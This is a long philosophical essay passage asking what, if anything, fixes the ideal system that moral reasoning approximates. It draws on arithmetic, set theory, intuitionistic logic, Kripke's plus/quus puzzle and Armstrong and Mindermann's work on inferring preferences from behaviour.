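Dai doubted that human moral reasoning lies close to a single well-behaved system, but he thought that much of mathematics does. Arithmetic is the clearest example, because mathematicians can check each other's proofs. For example, a short proof shows that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Suppose that some fraction p/q equals √2, with any common factors cancelled so that p and q are not both even. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even, and so is p. If p = 2r, then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², which makes q even as well. This contradicts the assumption, so no such fraction exists.

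Anyone who knows some algebra can check these steps, whatever their mood and whichever other theorems they learned first. As Dai noted of proofs in general, no later proof can overturn the result if the axioms are consistent. Mathematicians do make mistakes, but a mistake in a proof is a particular step that doesn't follow, and whoever made it usually agrees once somebody points it out. Moral arguments seldom end in this kind of agreement. Ben can accept that each step of Anna's argument for multiplying follows from the one before and still reject her premise that the strong feeling for one stranger is the sound one.

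The proviso about consistency is necessary. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system with enough arithmetic and with axioms that a machine could list cannot prove its own consistency, and can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. Mathematicians trust the usual axioms because long use has produced no contradiction and because the axioms seem obviously true of the numbers.

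Checkable proofs make a system well-behaved, but they don't make it the only system that mathematical reasoning approximates, since people can check proofs from rival axioms just as easily. There is a single such system only if something determines what mathematicians are reasoning about.

### What fixes the numbers

In Yudkowsky's *Logical Pinpointing*, a speaker tries to explain numbers to a logician who has never heard of them. The speaker begins with 0 and says that every number has a successor, the next number along. The logician pictures two numbers that are each other's successors, so the speaker adds that 0 is not the successor of any number. The logician then pictures a path from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 1, so the speaker adds that no two numbers share a successor. These rules allow the familiar 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also allow extra chains of numbers alongside them that stretch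 endlessly in both directions.

The last axiom, *induction*, removes the extra chains. If 0 has some property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it. Being reachable from 0 by counting is such a property, so every number is reachable from 0.

Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that these axioms are *categorical*, which means that any two collections satisfying them have the same structure. Suppose Eva and Felix each have such a collection. We can match Eva's 0 with Felix's 0, and whenever two of their numbers match, we can match the successors of those numbers too. Eva's 0 then has a partner, and so does the successor of every number that has one, so by induction all her numbers have partners. By the same reasoning, all of Felix's numbers have partners too. The two collections therefore have the same structure, and any statement of arithmetic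 that is true of Eva's is also true of Felix's.

Dedekind's proof needs induction to hold for all properties, and claims about all properties belong to *second-order* logic. *First-order* logic allows general claims only about objects, so a first-order version of arithmetic has a separate induction axiom for each property that its language can express. These axioms do not exclude extra chains. We can show this by adding a name, c, and the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", and so on. Any finite selection of the axioms is true of the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough one. By a basic theorem about first-order logic, all of them can therefore be true together. In the resulting *non-standard model*, c is larger than every ordinary number, so counting down from c would never reach 0.

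In every model of the first-order axioms, 19 × 103 is 1,957, because the axioms imply it. The models differ on statements that the axioms leave undecided. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) gives the example of a computer that searches for a proof that 0 = 1 from the axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, the search never ends. But in some non-standard models it ends after a number of minutes larger than every ordinary number.

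Nobody means to be talking about such models, but it is disputed whether second-order logic explains how people exclude them. A sceptic can ask what "all properties" covers. Extra chains are impossible if it covers every possible way of dividing the numbers into two groups, but possible if it covers a narrower range that leaves out the property of being reachable from 0. The usual rules of second-order proof are sound on either reading. Someone who replies "I mean absolutely all properties" is relying on a grasp of arbitrary collections of numbers, which is hardly clearer than a grasp of numbers. Clarke-Doane thinks knowledge of what follows in second-order logic is at least as mysterious as knowledge of arithmetic.

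The philosopher Charles Parsons suggested a way to avoid talking about all properties. Eva and Felix can carry out Dedekind's matching themselves, as long as each applies induction to whatever properties the other can express. This explains how two people in conversation can be confident that their numbers have the same structure, although a sceptic could still ask whether that structure is the ordinary one.

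Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, gives another argument that arithmetic is unique. A proof is a finite list of lines, and a list is finite if some ordinary number counts its lines. If there were no fact about which numbers are ordinary, there would be no fact about what counts as a proof, a sentence or a consistent theory. So anyone who says that mathematics is only about which theorems follow from which axioms has already assumed a definite arithmetic.

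The physicist Sean Carroll has suggested that if the universe contains a limited number of things, there may be no truth about sums too large for anything in it to represent. Clarke-Doane answers that even a theory of a finite universe needs a grammar, and that the usual theory of grammar sets no limit on the length of a sentence. He considers replacing that theory of grammar an important unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, there is a strong case that everyone approximates arithmetic when they count, unless more radical skeptics are right that nothing fixes what a person means even by "plus".

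### Which sets exist?

The case for a single system is weaker in set theory, which was Dai's own example of an exception. Mathematicians can translate nearly all of their subject into statements about sets, and most accept a list of axioms called ZFC. The C stands for the *axiom of choice*, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. Bertrand Russell illustrated the axiom with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. The rule "take the left one" selects a shoe from every pair, but no such rule selects a sock, so we need the axiom to guarantee that a selection of socks exists.

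The axiom of choice is useful but has some strange consequences. It implies that one could in principle divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Some mathematicians saw results like this as a reason to reject the axiom, though most now use it freely. Gödel showed in the 1930s that it can't be disproved from the other standard axioms of set theory if those are consistent, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it can't be proved from them either.

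They obtained the same pair of results for a question about infinite sizes. Two sets have the same size if their members pair off exactly. The even numbers pair off with the whole numbers (2 with 1, 4 with 2 and so on), so the two sets have the same size. Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a continuous line, do not pair off with the whole numbers, so there are more real numbers. His *continuum hypothesis* is that no set has a size between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers.

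Gödel described a universe containing only sets that can be built stage by stage from definitions. It satisfies ZFC, and the continuum hypothesis is true in it. Cohen invented a method called *forcing*. *The set-theoretic multiverse* (Hamkins, 2011) compares it to the introduction of the square root of −1. No real number has a square of −1, but mathematicians can add a new object that does and work out the rules of the larger system. In forcing, a set theorist starts with one universe of sets and adds a carefully chosen new object, along with everything that can be built from it. The larger universe still satisfies ZFC. By adding enough new real numbers, Cohen produced a universe in which some set has an intermediate size, so the continuum hypothesis is false there.

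If ZFC is consistent, nobody can prove or refute the continuum hypothesis from it. David Hilbert put the hypothesis first on his list of problems in 1900. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) points out that Hilbert asked for a proof, and distinguishes the task of proving the hypothesis in ZFC, which is impossible, from the question of whether it is true. Mathematicians still disagree about whether it is true, and even about whether the question has an answer.

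On the *universe view*, there is exactly one universe of sets, and the continuum hypothesis is either true or false in it. On this view, the hypothesis's independence from ZFC shows only that ZFC is too weak to decide it. Supporters point to stronger axioms, which assert that certain extremely large infinite sets exist and have given increasingly stable answers to other questions about the real numbers. They have hoped to find another axiom that seems natural and decides the continuum hypothesis. *Mathematical conceptualism* reports one attempt, in which Hugh Woodin proposed an axiom that would make the hypothesis false. Woodin later turned to a different axiom that would make it true.

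Joel David Hamkins defends the *multiverse view*, on which there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and all of these universes are real. The continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. Hamkins considers the question settled, because set theorists know in great detail how to make the hypothesis true or false. In *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012), he argues that set theorists will not find an obviously true axiom that proves or refutes the hypothesis, because they have worked in both kinds of universe and would not accept as obvious a principle that made one kind unreal.

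Hamkins also describes a history that would have supported the universe view, in which independence results were rare and mathematicians resolved the few that arose by noticing self-evident principles they had overlooked. Instead, forcing produced an enormous variety of universes. *From geometry to geology* (2016) claims that no model of set theory had won enough support to count as the right one, and that no new axiom had received serious consideration as a natural addition to ZFC. The second claim seems too strong given Woodin's proposals.

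Solomon Feferman thought that the continuum hypothesis might not be a definite question. It concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers, an idea he considered too vague to settle the hypothesis and impossible to sharpen "without violating what it is supposed to be about". He proposed that a statement is definite in a theory if the theory proves that the statement is either true or false. He described a theory that treats the real numbers as a definite set but does not assume that every set has a definite collection of subsets. He conjectured that this theory could not prove "the continuum hypothesis is true or it is false", and Rathjen (2014) proved him right in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories*. Rathjen left readers to draw their own conclusions. The result need not trouble supporters of the universe view, because they would not accept the theory's restrictions.

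These views differ about what set theorists are approximating. If the universe view is correct, there is one ideal system, and humans know only part of it. If Hamkins is right, there are many, and Cantor's thinking about sets didn't single one out. If Feferman is right, the best idealisation of that thinking doesn't determine an answer to Cantor's question. People on all sides agree about what does and doesn't follow from ZFC, so their disagreement doesn't come from careless proofs.

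One way to choose between axioms is to treat them like laws of physics and mathematical intuitions like observations, and to prefer the axioms that best fit the intuitions. Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023) argue in *Intuition and Observation* that the comparison fails because scientists agree on the data their laws have to fit, but there is no similar agreement on the intuitions. The method resembles the search for reflective equilibrium in ethics and has the same weakness, since people who start with different intuitions may end with different axioms.

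The multiverse may also be hard to confine to sets. As Hamkins notes, John von Neumann observed in 1925 that a set can be finite in one model of set theory and infinite in another. *The Copernican Multiverse of Sets* (2020) extends the multiverse to universes with different notions of *well-foundedness*, which concerns whether a sequence of sets, each a member of the one before, can go on for ever. If no universe is privileged, it is hard to say which one contains the ordinary numbers. Clarke-Doane accepts many universes of sets but only one arithmetic, so he needs his separate argument that the idea of a proof depends on the ordinary numbers.

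### Which steps count as proof?

Mathematicians also disagree about what follows from what. In classical mathematics, every statement is either true or false, a principle called the *law of excluded middle*. L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded *intuitionism* in the early twentieth century, rejected it as a general law because he thought mathematics consisted of mental constructions. For an intuitionist, a proof that some number exists must provide the number or a method of finding it, and a proof that one of two statements is true must show which.

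A classical proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The number √2 raised to the power √2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, it is an example, because √2 is irrational. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives an example. The exponents multiply to √2 × √2 = 2, so the result is √2 squared, which is 2.

A classical mathematician accepts this proof, but an intuitionist does not, because it doesn't determine which case holds and so doesn't provide an example. They can both accept the conclusion, though, because an intuitionist can prove it with a specific example. Raising √2 to the power log₂9, the power to which one must raise 2 to get 9, gives exactly 3. And log₂9 is irrational, because if it were a fraction m/n, then 2ᵐ would equal 9ⁿ, and an even number would equal an odd one.

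The classical mathematician who accepts the proof and the intuitionist who rejects it are both applying their rules correctly, and more time, a better memory or a calmer mood would not change either verdict. Both sets of rules are consistent as far as anyone knows, and neither is affected by the order in which people learn theorems. Classical and intuitionistic mathematics are therefore two well-behaved systems that give different verdicts on the same argument.

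In arithmetic, the difference is limited. Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1933 how to translate every theorem of classical arithmetic into one that intuitionists can prove. The translation weakens "there is an example" to "it is impossible that there is no example", and an intuitionist can accept that the proof about √2 establishes this weaker claim. The two sides differ more over continuous quantities. According to *A transcendental view on the continuum* (2015), in many mathematical settings that use intuitionistic logic, every function from real numbers to real numbers is continuous. A classical mathematician will offer as a counterexample the function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others, which jumps at 0. An intuitionist can reply that this rule does not give every number a value, because there is no general method for deciding whether a number is negative. Even if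 the first million decimal places are all zeros, the next digit might make the number slightly less than 0.

The choice of logic also interacts with the choice of axioms. Rathjen sets out Radu Diaconescu's argument that the axiom of choice can bring back excluded middle. Take any statement S that can be used to define a set. Let A contain 0, and also 1 if S is true. Let B contain 1, and also 0 if S is true. Neither set is empty, so the axiom gives a function that picks a member from each. If it picks the same number from both, then S is true, because A and B share a member only if S is true. If it picks different numbers, then A and B are different sets, so S is false, because A and B would be the same set if S were true. Therefore, S is either true or false.

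Suppose a student finds both the axiom of choice and the intuitionist's standard of proof attractive. If she commits to the axiom first, this argument will lead her to classical mathematics. If she commits to the standard of proof first, she will have to restrict the axiom. The system she ends up with can therefore depend on the order of her commitments, even though the theorems within each system do not depend on the order in which anyone proves them.

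Classical logic fits most mathematicians' practice better than intuitionistic logic does, so it may be the closest idealisation of how they reason. But as Clarke-Doane points out, nobody denies that some conclusions follow classically and others follow intuitionistically. People disagree about which relation the word "follows" refers to, and about which one ought to guide their reasoning. The number of mathematicians who reason classically is more relevant to what the word refers to than to how people ought to reason.

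### The Pythagorean reply

A commenter told Dai that moral thinkers may resemble the Pythagoreans in reasoning badly about a subject that was not itself confused. The commenter also thought it quite plausible that Pythagoreans would have solved some problems differently depending on their state of mind or how someone framed the question. The proof that √2 is irrational would still have shown that they were approximating something, even if a psychologist had found order effects as large as those in the trolley experiments and concluded otherwise.

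This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that order effects alone show there is no ideal system. But it doesn't show that moral thinkers are in the Pythagoreans' position, which would require that there be something for a moral Euclid to discover. The commenter tried to shift the burden of proof by asking Dai for a comparably complex subject that people had found impossible to reason about carefully. The commenter thought that even theology didn't qualify, because theologians had reasoned carefully with slightly tidied versions of religious concepts, and their main problem was that the concepts referred to nothing real.

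Dai answered with the question "Which sets really exist?", and mentioned the extremely large sets that some set theorists believe in. This is a good example of something slightly different from what the commenter had asked for. Set theorists reason very carefully about such sets and can often prove what would follow if they existed, but they have no agreed way to find out whether the sets do exist. So the example supports Dai's doubt that there is only one system to approximate more than his doubt that the system is well-behaved. In ethics, people often can't agree even on what follows from what, so moral reasoning may have both problems.

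Another commenter found it disheartening that moral thinkers had made so little progress towards agreement since before mathematics began. Someone replied that this was unsurprising, because the number line is one of the simplest structures people can conceive, whereas human preference is one of the most complex things they have encountered and arouses much stronger feelings. That would explain the slow progress, but it is also a reason to doubt that careful work would lead to a single system. A few short axioms are enough to describe the numbers, while a description of human values might need thousands of details, and two good descriptions could differ on any detail that people's judgements leave open.

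A third commenter warned against applying strict logic to loose concepts, and gave a joke proof that every positive whole number is interesting. If some were not, there would be a smallest uninteresting number, and being the smallest would make it interesting. The argument has the same form as a sound proof, but "interesting" is too vague for anyone to check it. Another reader suggested replacing the word with an exact substitute, such as a number about which one can say a few distinctive things. This would allow careful reasoning, but someone else could choose a different substitute that fits the ordinary word equally well. Moral philosophers face the same problem when they define "harm" or "fair".

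Even Euclid's success eventually led to more than one system. Euclid assumed that if a line crosses two others and the inside angles on one side add up to less than 180°, the two lines meet on that side. Mathematicians tried for some two thousand years to prove this *parallel postulate* from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century they discovered consistent geometries in which it is false. The postulate is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, and in pure geometry there is no question of which lines are the real ones.

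### Why ethics may be less forgiving

Clarke-Doane believes that all of mathematics except arithmetic is like geometry in this respect. *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* (Clarke-Doane, 2020) starts from Paul Benacerraf's 1973 problem of how people come to have true beliefs about sets if mathematical facts are independent of human minds and sets have no effect on anyone. *Pluralists* answer that there are many kinds of set-like things, so people with different axioms would also have had true beliefs, though about different things. On this view, if two people disagree about the axiom of choice, the one who accepts it is right about sets and the other is right about what Clarke-Doane calls "shmets". They can stop arguing about which axiom is true and ask which concept is more useful for the work they want to do.

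If pluralism is also true of ethics, there are several ought-like properties, and every consistent moral theory correctly describes one of them. In some situation, a person ought₁ to kill one person to save five and ought₂ not to. They may know both facts and still wonder whether to kill. Geometers can agree that one will study Euclidean lines while another studies hyperbolic lines, but this person must either kill the one or let the five die.

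Clarke-Doane concludes that knowing what one ought to do does not settle what to do. He thinks that even a person with perfect self-control who knows every moral fact would still have to choose which of the ought-like properties to follow. He calls this the *new open question argument*, after G. E. Moore's 1903 argument that someone can know every descriptive fact about an act and still wonder whether it is good.

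If Clarke-Doane is right, whether the ideal system is unique matters more in ethics than in mathematics. Suppose that one well-behaved system close to Anna and Ben's reasoning implies that they should give their money, and another implies that they should keep it. A set theorist in a similar position could publish one paper assuming the continuum hypothesis and another assuming that it is false, but Anna can't both give her money and keep it. Even if only one system were nearby, Clarke-Doane's argument suggests that she could know what it implies and still ask whether to act on it.

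The philosopher Ramon Das objects that mathematics and ethics are alike here, because pluralism about sets also leaves open the practical question of which concept of set to use. Clarke-Doane replies that nobody expects mathematical facts to settle what to do, whereas guiding action is the main purpose of moral inquiry. This reply seems fair, but it makes Clarke-Doane's argument an objection to what many philosophers expect of moral facts, not to the existence of those facts.

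In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund (2020) argues that the existence of other ought-like properties is not worrying in itself. Let "ought+" apply to everything one ought to do except helping someone across the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but it gives nobody a reason to hesitate before helping on a Thursday. Eklund thinks a rival property is worrying only if it could have the same *normative role*, meaning that the conventions of some language could make a word for it guide deliberation as "ought" does. He imagines a community whose word "ought" has the same role as ours but applies to different acts. Its members could know everything about what they "ought" to do in their sense, and reliably do it, while often doing what they ought not to do in ours.

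A similar restriction makes sense for ideal systems. Ought+ is as consistent and order-insensitive as ought, but it conflicts with what people judge on Thursdays, so it is further from their reasoning. The systems that matter to Anna are those that fit her reasoning about as well as the closest one does, and the plenitude of properties alone doesn't show that there is more than one such system.

Sarah McGrath (2025) questions whether "ought" has any real rivals. Some philosophers hold that anything just like consciousness would be consciousness, and she suggests that the same might be true of moral properties. Clarke-Doane answers that people could still ask whether to consult moral properties at all. Someone deciding whether to rescue a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and that help is possible, but not that helping would be good. McGrath suggests that moral theories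 might instead explain why the things to do are the things to do. Clarke-Doane fears that this would make moral theories no more practical than psychology or economics.

McGrath also gives an example where the facts do settle a question of this kind, since knowing what will happen surely settles what to expect. Clarke-Doane replies with a case from logic. In some systems where a statement can be both true and false, P and "if P then Q" can both be true while Q is false. Someone who takes such a system seriously can accept both premises and still wonder whether to infer Q. The question can therefore arise for a philosopher who doubts a basic rule of inference, but it is less clear that it arises for anyone else, since most people who learn that it will rain simply expect rain.

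The most direct objection is that there is no gap between asking what one ought to do and asking what to do. In *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, which discusses Clarke-Doane's 2020 book, Berry suggests that a person who understands the word "ought" can't sincerely accept "I ought to do this" without intending to do it, leaving aside weakness of will and inner conflict. Learning how an alien community deliberates might make her reconsider what she ought to do, but not whether to do what she ought.

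Clarke-Doane (2026) answers a version of this objection in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, on a book by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. He asks what it means for moral knowledge to "settle" what to do. If settling is a factual relation, then there is a rival relation, settling*, and one can ask whether to settle or settle*. If calling the matter settled expresses a commitment instead of stating a fact, then it is the commitment that ends the questions. He accepts that his argument does not apply to non-cognitivists who think that judging what one ought to do just is deciding what to do.

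In the same comments he considers whether one ought-like property might be special because it marks a deeper division in the world than its rivals do. He borrows a reply from Eklund. If two communities used "tasty" for different foods, and all the foods one community liked contained the same chemical element, that community's word would mark a deeper division in nature, but nobody would conclude that its members had better taste. Likewise, if one of the two systems near Anna's reasoning were simpler or more natural than the other, she would still need a reason to think that this matters to whether she should give her money away.

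Clarke-Doane nevertheless describes practical questions as objective, because a person has to do one thing and can't settle which by distinguishing several senses of "ought". Eklund calls this "forced uniqueness" and argues that it is very different from a question having a correct answer independent of what anyone thinks. Berry similarly doubts that a person who takes a stand must believe that the facts specially favour it. The example of Anna and Ben supports Eklund and Berry, because each has to do something with their money, but that doesn't make either one's choice correct.

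## What could determine which ideal system a person's moral reasoning approximates?

In August 2008, a reader signing as Richard, evidently the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, asked Yudkowsky what determines which "abstract idealized dynamic" a person is referring to when they talk about right and wrong. Chappell argued that the physical facts about a brain fit many different computations, depending on which details an observer keeps and which they treat as noise. Insisting that one way of idealising the brain is simply the right one would add a further fact that nothing explains.

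The calculator that shows 1,959 has a milder form of the same problem. Its damaged circuits perfectly carry out the rule "multiply, but give 1,959 for 19 × 103". But the calculator was built to multiply, and nobody built human beings to reason about morality. As another reader remarked, only natural selection "designed" them, by favouring whatever made more copies of their genes. Few people would accept that as the standard for a moral judgement.

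One reader replied that people mean whatever computation their brain performs when they wonder what to do, even if they can't inspect it. Chappell answered that this doesn't answer his question, because he was asking which computation that is. Another reader pointed out that physical facts always leave some room for different models, and bridges stand up anyway. That is reassuring when the rival models agree about whether the bridge will hold, but less so for Anna and Ben, because the two systems near their reasoning disagree about what they should do with their money.

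A third reader proposed a test. If Bob has miscalculated, he will calculate correctly once someone shows him the mistake. If he and Sally are performing different calculations, no demonstration will bring them to agree, and they will be enemies. Chappell thought path-dependence ruins this test. Suppose Bob's friends could correct him in several ways, each leading him to a different conclusion that he would then hold against any further argument. None of these conclusions is a better candidate than the others for what Bob's original morality implied. Chappell suspected that such cases are very common, and that if they are, there are probably no facts about what anyone's morality is.

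That last step may go too far. Bob might reach different conclusions about charity by different routes and still condemn slavery by every route. His morality would then be definite about slavery but not about charity. How much it left open would depend on how many of his conclusions vary this way, and nobody in the discussion had evidence about that.

Chappell also worried that Yudkowsky's view made it impossible to be stubbornly wrong. If Bob holds contradictory moral beliefs and no argument can move him, the contradictions seem to be part of the computation that he is performing correctly. Chappell later added that, on Yudkowsky's view, a person can know in advance that their own fundamental values are right, because those values fix what they mean by "right". A defender replied that people can be mistaken about what their fundamental values are, since introspection is unreliable. But Bob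 can be mistaken about his values only if something makes one set of values his, and Chappell was asking what that something is.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke had raised the same problem for arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. (Everyone has some such limit, and Kripke chose a low one for convenience.) A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5.

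Her past answers fit both functions equally well. She may remember learning a method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting the combined heap, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so that it means something different for heaps she has never counted.

Kripke raised two objections to the natural reply that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125. First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, she is disposed to answer 115, and anyone who infers her rule from her dispositions must conclude that she means a function for which 115 is correct.

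Kripke argued against identifying her rule by what she would answer under ideal conditions, with unlimited time, memory and attention. He thought nobody knows what a person with a brain big enough for this would say, and she might go mad. We could stipulate that the larger brain goes on applying her rule correctly, but we would first need to know which rule was hers. An ideal version of her would answer 125 if she means plus and 5 if she means quus. Kripke added that even a perfect prediction of her answer would not explain why she ought to give it.

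Yudkowsky's proposal faces the same difficulty, as does any distinction between competence and performance. He needs the ideal system to separate a person's correct judgements from their slips, but we seem to need to know which judgements are slips before we can identify the ideal system.

Nobody really adds by quus, and most people who hear the sceptic's suggestion feel sure it can be answered. In ethics, however, a rival rule can be a view that people actually hold. Most of a person's judgements about helping others concern a handful of people. Those judgements fit the rule that the suffering of n people matters n times as much as the suffering of one, but they may fit equally well a rule on which concern grows with the number of sufferers at first and then levels off. The two rules differ enormously in what they imply about a million strangers. Under the second, Anna and Ben could have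 kept both of the feelings they started with, and someone who dismissed that rule as no less contrived than quus would be taking a side in a moral dispute.

Kripke's own response, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was to stop looking for a fact about the individual. A community treats someone as meaning plus if her answers agree with everyone else's often enough, and corrects her when they don't. He denied that this makes the community's answer true by definition. This check works for addition because nearly everyone agrees about nearly every sum. A community that is divided, as people are about how much to give to strangers, has no common practice to check anyone against.

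### Short descriptions and natural properties

We might choose plus over quus because it is easier to describe. Kripke thought that this misunderstood the sceptic. Simplicity helps us decide which of two hypotheses is probably true when there is already a fact for them to be about, and the sceptic doubts that there is one. But we could define the system a person approximates as the one that best balances being short with fitting what the person thinks.

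Information theory provides an exact way to balance a system's simplicity against its fit with a person's judgements. We add the length of the system's rule to the length of the list of exceptions needed to recover all of the person's judgements, both in bits. The best system has the smallest total. Suppose someone has made 1,000 yes-or-no moral judgements and we have two candidate systems.

| | Short rule | Long rule |
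|---|---|---|
| Length of the rule | 100 bits | 500 bits |
| Judgements that don't fit | 200 | 50 |
| Length of the list of exceptions | about 720 bits | about 280 bits |
| Total | about 820 bits | about 780 bits |

The long rule's total is only slightly lower, and a different language for writing rules could easily add 50 bits to it and reverse the result. If the person had made only 500 judgements, with the same proportion of exceptions, the short rule would have the lower total, at about 460 bits against 640. It would be strange if the standard for her moral judgements depended on how many of them we had collected.

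We could avoid this by considering every judgement she would ever be disposed to make. But with so much data, it is worth adding a clause to the rule for every regular mistake. For example, if a child always forgets to carry, "he adds each column and writes down only the last digit" is a much shorter account of his answers than "he adds" with an endless list of exceptions. This method separates regular patterns from random errors, so regular mistakes become part of the rule. Many of the effects psychologists have found in moral judgement are regular in this way, such as the tendency to condemn flipping the switch after considering the push.

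David Lewis proposed a different kind of constraint in 1983. He held that some properties, which he called *natural*, mark real similarities between things, while others group things arbitrarily. Being an electron is natural, but being either an electron or a teacup isn't. Lewis thought that the content of people's words and thoughts is whatever best combines naturalness with fit to how people use them. Adding is more natural than quadding (Kripke's term for using quus), so someone whose behaviour fits both is adding. Lewis could answer Kripke's complaint about simplicity because he thought that naturalness helps make an interpretation correct, rather than merely being evidence for it.

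In 2003, the philosopher Brian Weatherson applied this idea to the definition of knowledge. Most philosophers no longer define knowledge as justified true belief, because someone can have good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, and they don't regard such a belief as knowledge. Weatherson argued that the definition might be correct anyway, if it describes a much more natural property than the complicated definitions that fit people's intuitions. In the same way, "save as many lives as possible" might be the ideal system even for people who firmly refuse to push the hiker, and their refusal would be a slip. Anyone who finds this incredible must think that fit should count for more, but Lewis didn't say exactly how to weigh fit against naturalness.

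Some philosophers, including Mark van Roojen (2006) and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016), have suggested that moral properties might be natural enough for the word "wrong" to refer to one of them, even when speakers disagree a good deal about which acts are wrong. If they are right, there could be a fact about which system people are approximating. But to find out which system it is, we would have to know which moral property is the natural one, and defenders of rival moral theories would each choose the property their own theory identifies with wrongness.

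### Correction in small steps

Other critics of Kripke have tried to give a richer account of dispositions. Simon Blackburn argued in 1984 that they include dispositions to check an answer and withdraw it. The woman who forgets to carry answers 115, but if she repeated the sum or counted marbles, she would notice the discrepancy and withdraw her answer. On this account, her rule is the one her own corrections lead towards, so no observer has to choose it for her. Quus is no longer a serious rival, because checking her work would never lead her from 125 to 5.

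The 2008 test for whether Bob had miscalculated was a simple version of this answer. Both versions need corrections to be confluent, meaning that people who correct their judgements in different ways can still reach the same judgements through further corrections. This holds in arithmetic, but not for Anna and Ben, who each corrected one of their feelings in light of the other and won't take the correction back. Both versions also need a way to tell which changes of mind count as corrections. Flattery, exhaustion and group pressure can all lead someone to withdraw a judgement for good, and to exclude them we would need a standard for good moral reasoning that doesn't come from the person's dispositions to change her mind.

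Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) defends dispositions against Kripke's objections, including the one about large numbers. People have dispositions to take small steps rather than a separate disposition for every sum. They add two digits, write down the result and carry a 1 to the next column. Together, these steps determine an answer even to a sum with a billion digits, which nobody would live to finish. We don't have to guess what a person would say if she had an enormous brain, because she can already take each step.

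On this kind of account, someone makes a mistake when she departs from what she does at each step in normal conditions, but we have to describe those conditions without mentioning the right answer. Paul Boghossian argued in 1989 that this is harder than it looks, because what someone says depends on everything else they believe, and there is no end to the beliefs that might interfere. Still, normal conditions are easier to describe for adding two digits than for a whole sum, since much less can go wrong.

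Moral thinking has small steps too. People imagine themselves in someone else's position, as when someone comes to see that slavery is wrong by imagining being the slave. They also notice that two cases are alike, or apply a principle to a new case. But a person who has mastered the steps of addition also knows how to combine them, and any legitimate way of combining them gives the same total. Anna and Ben have both mastered the step of extending a feeling from one stranger to a million, and the reverse step. Their dispositions may fix the result of each step but not which step comes first. Warren's approach would then give a definite verdict for each sequence of steps, however long, but sequences that end in different verdicts would each give a different candidate for the ideal system.

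### Values and the mistakes people make in pursuing them

Researchers in artificial intelligence have met the same problem when trying to build machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a combination of a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner, p, takes a reward function and produces a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. For moral judgement, we can think of the reward function as the ideal system and the planner as an account of how the person falls short of it.

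Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the policy anyway. A person's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Nor would asking the person, because an answer is also behaviour.

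Suppose that Gita gives to genuine charities and refuses fraudulent collectors. Here are two explanations of what she does.

| | Genuine charity | Fraudulent collector |
|---|---|---|
| Value of giving, under R | +1 | −1 |
| Value of refusing, under R | −1 | +1 |
| Action with the highest value under R | Give | Refuse |
| Value of giving, under −R | −1 | +1 |
| Value of refusing, under −R | +1 | −1 |
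| Action with the lowest value under −R | Give | Refuse |

According to the first explanation, Gita wants money to reach people in need, and she acts sensibly. According to the second, she wants fraudsters to prosper, and she always does the opposite of what she wants. If she says that she disapproves of fraud, the second explanation still fits, because she would also say the opposite of what she thinks.

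Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first explanation to the second, even though the second seems absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, one to the values and one to the planner, so the programs are almost the same length.

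Some even stranger explanations are about as short as possible. In one, nothing has any value for Gita, and her planner simply produces whatever she does. In another, whatever she does has a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0, so she never makes a mistake. A third reverses both the values and the planner of the second, so she is always mistaken. Each can be written as a description of her behaviour plus a few extra instructions. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function produces that behaviour. The second explanation is an exact version of the trivial reading of Yudkowsky's claim.

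The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is written as "0" and all its rivals need thousands of symbols, so the theorems about simplicity apply to languages that can express basic operations briefly, such as changing a sign. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, an explanation that is ten bits shorter than its rival in such a language is about a thousand times as probable. But another reasonable language could easily make the rival shorter.

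Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are biases and how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full explanation would have to give its size in each case.

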